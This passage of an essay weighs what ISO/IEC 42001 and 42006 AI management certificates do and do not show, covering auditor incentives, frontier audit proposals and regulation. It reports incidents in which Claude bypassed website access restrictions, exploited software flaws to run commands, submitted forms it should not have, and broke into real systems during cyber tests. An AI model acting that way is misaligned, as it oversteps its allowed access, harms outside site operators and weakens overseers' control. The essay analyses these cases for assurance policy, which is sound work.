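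ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to have insurance or an equivalent that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to the client's annual revenue. A note states, "This is not product liability," and limits the cover to damage from a breach of organisational obligations caused by non-compliance with 42001 during certification. If criminals used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not treat this cover as a guarantee of the model. The hospital might have an argument if the certifier had overlooked a missing control, but 42006 does not create a right to sue, and whether a court would accept the argument depends on national law.

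### One kind of audit

In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), Sam De Silva, a partner at CMS and a member of BSI's AI committee, says 42006 should give boards, regulators and the public confidence that auditors have examined AI management systems "with consistency and depth". BSI distributes De Silva's executive briefing on the standard.

A more careful view comes from Esther Mallowah, who sits on the same BSI committee and heads technology policy at ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. In the same article, Mallowah calls 42006 a helpful tool for improving the quality of AI audits, but stresses that it applies to "a very specific audit", that of an AI management system against 42001. It does not cover all AI auditing and assurance, "as can sometimes be assumed", and Mallowah notes that no comprehensive framework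 of that kind exists. Following 42006 therefore shows that a firm can audit management systems, but not that it can test a model for bias or dangerous capabilities. A buyer who needs such a test would need separate evidence that the firm can do it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The client chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another when the contract ends. A certifier known for refusing certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one. The ban on consulting does not remove this pressure, because it comes from the audit fee itself.

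ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It must identify conflicts of interest, document any remaining risk, and consult a balanced group of outside parties. If a related firm has advised a client, the recognised safeguard is to wait two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids certifiers to outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The accreditation body checks compliance with these rules and observes some audits in person. A certifier that granted certificates too easily would risk its accreditation, and with it much of the value of its certificates, but this deterrent depends on the accreditation body noticing.

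BSI's position raises a second concern. As the UK's national standards body, it convened the British experts who worked on 42006, and it also sells the audits that the standard governs. NSAI combines the same two roles in Ireland. BSI's announcement of 42006 mixes these roles by presenting BSI as the national standards body and mentioning KPMG Australia as a company it has certified. BSI could benefit from rules that suit large, established certifiers. But it cannot write an international standard alone, since SC 42 has dozens of national members. Its British certification work is also accredited by a separate organisation, UKAS. The arrangement gives outsiders a fair reason to ask whether BSI bent the text in its own favour, but no public evidence shows that it did.

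The best evidence on client-paid auditors comes from a different field, pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For 233 of 473 plants, selected at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

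Under the old arrangements, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more honestly at plants that did not choose or pay them, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants under the new arrangements also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations.

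ISO/IEC 42006 includes none of these changes. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors earn nothing extra for accuracy. The closest equivalent to a repeat measurement is the accreditor's witness audit, but auditors know they are being observed during it, whereas auditors in Gujarat could not tell which readings someone would check later.

The comparison is limited because a second engineer can remeasure a factory's emissions, while much of a 42001 audit consists of judgments about documents and interviews. The law also required Gujarat's factories to be audited, whereas companies seek 42001 certification voluntarily, which could make them more sincere or more inclined to look for a lenient auditor. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on 42001 audits, so the rate of undeserved certificates is unknown. An accreditor could start to estimate this rate by sending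 a second team, unannounced, to re-examine a random sample of the records behind issued certificates.

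## Is a baseline enough for frontier developers?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not prohibit any model capability. It does not require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A frontier developer could therefore set a lax limit, follow its own procedures, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that any stricter limit would have to come from a law or contract.

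In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) count 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task). They think the standard's list of roles is hard to apply to frontier AI because one company can both produce and provide a model, and customers who retrain the model start to look like producers too.

They also describe how older industries limit risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, the levels of performance at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Such a threshold describes what a model could do, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way or how many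 people would be hurt. SC 42 therefore had no accepted risk limit for frontier models to copy into the standard.

Frontier developers' own safety frameworks have a similar weakness. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with ISO's risk management standards, though not with 42001 itself. The frameworks include thresholds, triggers for testing and, in some cases, outside assessment. But they often fail to define risk, justify the thresholds or explain what a test result means for the likelihood and severity of harm, all of which the ISO standards emphasise.

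Each company writes its own framework, so it can pick a convenient threshold there too. But it publishes the framework, so outsiders can object. Companies usually keep the risk criteria behind a 42001 certificate private.

### What a frontier assessment asks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and the table compares the lower two with a 42001 audit.

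| | Frontier safety assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the developer's safety claims true, and are its practices good enough? | Does the management system meet the standard and work in practice? |
| Limit on danger | The developer's policies, the law and industry best practice | Risk criteria that the organisation sets, taking account of the law |
| Tests of the model | Auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and try to get past the safeguards | None required; auditors check how the client manages its tests |
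| Access | Several versions of the model, then its reasoning and some internals | Documents, records and interviews |
| Length | Weeks to a few months at the lowest level, months or more at the next | About four to eleven days for a first audit, by Tamura's estimate |
| Between audits | Some continuous monitoring at the higher of the two levels | A yearly surveillance audit and the client's own checks |

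Much of what the middle column describes is still only planned. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier auditing as they define it does not yet exist, and that early pilots have reached only the lowest level. In one pilot, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. So a developer that gave up its 42001 audit today could not buy a full frontier audit instead.

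Part of the proposal also supports auditing management. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing one model can mislead, because a developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. They want auditors to study the company as a whole, including who makes decisions and how it responds to incidents, and they note that outside assessors currently pay little attention to this. A 42001 audit covers some of this. But if a client certifies only its best-run product, readers may make the same mistake and take the result as a verdict on the whole company.

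Few firms could offer both strong AI expertise and strong compliance reviewing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) rates six kinds of potential reviewer. Evaluation firms such as METR rate high on AI expertise but low on compliance reviews, while the Big Four accounting firms rate low on AI expertise and high on compliance reviews. Specialist AI audit firms, whose work includes 42001, rate medium on both and typically know applications better than the underlying models. One solution is to hire more than one reviewer.

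In *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, Kavanagh (2026) draws on research into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use, and argues that the real safety work begins once a company is certified. Treating the certificate as a starting point is fair as long as the company goes on to do that work.

### The trust-mark argument

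In an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM as certificate holders. Anthropic and AWS have announced their certificates themselves. Bologa notes that the AWS, Google and Microsoft certificates cover parts of those companies' AI operations, and gives no scope for OpenAI's or IBM's certificates.

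Bologa calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". Governments have been slow to offer an alternative. The EU has postponed some of its most demanding rules until 2027 and 2028, and the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Nervous corporate customers want evidence that an outsider has examined a supplier. Bologa concludes that "the market is already deciding what counts as safe", while accepting that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

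The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Bologa quotes one company, the AI video firm Synthesia, which found the standards useful, and offers no data on what buyers think a certificate means. The list of holders suggests that the certificate helps to sell AI, but that doesn't mean anyone has judged the AI safe. If six large competitors all hold it, a buyer can't use it to tell which is the most careful.

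Buyers also have trouble checking it. Tesseract Academy (2026), in *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls*, searched more than 9,000 records from UKAS's public register and found no mention of 42001, nine months after BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation. The consultancy, which sells checks of this kind, advises buyers to ask for three things:

- the certificate number
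- the names of the certifier and its accreditor, and the date of the accreditation for 42001
- the list of Annex A controls that the supplier left out.

### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' websites, including some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the actions took place in tests and internal use, and that Anthropic has since cut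 live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, before it released Haiku 4.5, and the announcement does not give the certificate's scope. If the scope covers only running commercial products, the certificate has no bearing on these incidents. If it covers Claude's development, there is a good argument that it should also cover testing, since under ISO/IEC 42006 certifiers are supposed to include all significant processes relevant to the AI system. Without knowing the scope, outsiders cannot fairly call these incidents a failure of certification.

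If the testing was in scope, the certificate was evidence of a process for managing the risks of those tests, not a prediction that Claude would respect a website's restrictions. An auditor could have asked whether the risk assessment covered what a model might do with live web access, who approved that access, and how soon anyone read the logs.

The incidents alone would not prove a nonconformity either, because the standard allows for occasional control failures. But when a control fails, Clause 10 requires the company to deal with the cause. Cutting web access prevents a repeat in those tests, but the cause may be Claude's readiness to work around restrictions, which would remain wherever Claude still has web access. Anthropic's next surveillance audit would fall around January 2027 on the usual cycle, and would be a good time to check whether the company has dealt with the cause.

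A separate set of incidents shows what a technical investigation can add. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, SecurityWeek reported. In August, while preparing material for METR, which is investigating the incidents, the company discovered that it had missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026. A 42001 auditor who sampled the records might have noticed the gap, but METR's investigation was more narrowly focused and prompted the company to return to the transcripts.

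### What can go on top

The standards community replies that 42001 was never meant to do this alone. ANSI made the point in June 2024, when it asked SC 42 to start work on certifying AI systems themselves. In ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), ANSI notes that there was no international guidance on setting up product certification schemes for these systems.

The result is ISO/IEC 42007, *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes*, which is still a draft. It has reached the enquiry phase, in which national bodies comment and vote. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 3 November 2026. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, whose staff member Susanne Kuch manages the project, expects publication in late 2027. Even then, 42007 will only be guidance for people who design certification schemes, and someone will still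 have to write a scheme for frontier models with requirements that a model can fail.

An early version from June 2024 proposed "joint certification", with one certificate for the AI system and a 42001 certificate for the organisation behind it. ISO/IEC (2024) recorded a split among the experts who commented. Some thought this was the strongest combination. Others did not want to rely on management systems at all, because the organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, which "may fall short of the level that some stakeholders would expect". Some conformity assessment experts therefore share the main objection from frontier safety.

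That draft also lists 25 properties that a scheme could assess, from accuracy to verifiability. Safety, security and controllability come closest to frontier safety concerns. The drafters expected to drop any property that nobody could turn into a measurable requirement, and such requirements are hard to write for dangerous capabilities.

SC 42 is also writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, but the committee's timelines are very slow for models that change every few months. Its September 2025 plan, published by ISO/IEC JTC 1, allowed up to 36 months for an introduction and a part on machine learning systems that do not keep learning after release, and five years or more for a part on systems that do. Another SC 42 group listed a "potential AGI related topic", also at five years or more.

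The AIQI Consortium points auditors to two existing standards for evaluating performance, ISO/IEC 4213 and ISO/IEC 29119-11, and to two work items, 23281 and 23282, that it expects to cover topics such as detecting hallucinations. But performance is different from dangerous capability. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a standard on the warning signs that a model is approaching dangerous capabilities, and suggests SC 42 as one of the bodies that could write it.

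Two private schemes are further along. Manimbo and Sigman, of Schellman, describe AIUC-1 as a framework for AI agents that combines governance requirements with technical evaluation and testing. They also recommend the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, which adds AI-specific security controls to an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 programme. A company can reach the second level of STAR for AI by combining a 42001 certificate with the alliance's questionnaire and scoring tool.

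Both schemes examine the technology more closely than 42001 does, but Schellman sells assessments and describes the schemes for businesses that deploy AI. Its description mentions no test of whether a model could help with biological weapons or escape human control. A frontier developer could add both schemes to its 42001 certificate and still need a separate assessment of those dangers.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) is a research version of the same idea for AI that controls physical machines. It leaves the auditor's conformity finding unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's security. Its test case is an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. Keeping the two results separate prevents people from mistaking one for the other.

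### The law in Europe and Colorado

European law is a useful outside test, because the EU needed standards that companies could use to show they comply with its AI Act. The European standards organisation CEN approved 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without modification, according to the text published by ISO/IEC. In July, CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC nevertheless published a separate standard on how providers of high-risk AI systems should organise and document their quality controls.

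The AI Act needed a separate standard because it places specific duties on the providers of particular systems, while 42001 lets an organisation choose its scope and set its own objectives. Once the European Commission formally recognises a standard written for the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. 42001 gives no such presumption, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a company with a 42001 system will have done much of the work. The Commission had not yet recognised the new quality standard when Bologa wrote in August 2026, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October, still describes the presumption as something to come.

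The EU's main instrument for frontier models is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, rather than either standard. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The EU thus uses 42001 as a general standard while writing more specific rules for high-risk systems and the most capable models.

Colorado appears to have been more generous. Manimbo and Sigman write that the Colorado AI Act recognises adherence to 42001 as a "potential safe harbor", a possible defence for a company accused of breaking the law. They last updated their article in April 2026, before the act was due to take effect, and the statute may have changed since. The act was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a defence under it would not show that 42001 is enough for a model that can write cyberattacks.

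### Do certificates change outcomes?

Nobody has yet shown that 42001 makes AI safer. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a few early studies that report benefits, such as better organisational practices around ethical AI. Better practices may well reduce harm, but a study would have to count incidents or test the systems to show it.

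The best comparison is probably ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which also lets companies set their own targets. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the study accounted for past emissions, past compliance and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. The study was observational, so some of the difference could still come from the kind of company that seeks certification.

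In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that some certified facilities put ISO 14001 into practice much more thoroughly than others, and that the thorough ones had better environmental performance. An outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of facility holds it.

These results give some reason to expect that 42001 will improve the average company's conduct, but they are weaker evidence about frontier developers. American regulators already limited air pollution and collected data on it, so a facility's managers had an external target and a way to measure progress. Neither exists for most dangerous capabilities. Pollution also adds up across thousands of sites, so a modest average improvement is worth having. With frontier AI, much of the danger may come from a single release by one of a handful of companies, and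 improving average conduct would do little to prevent it.
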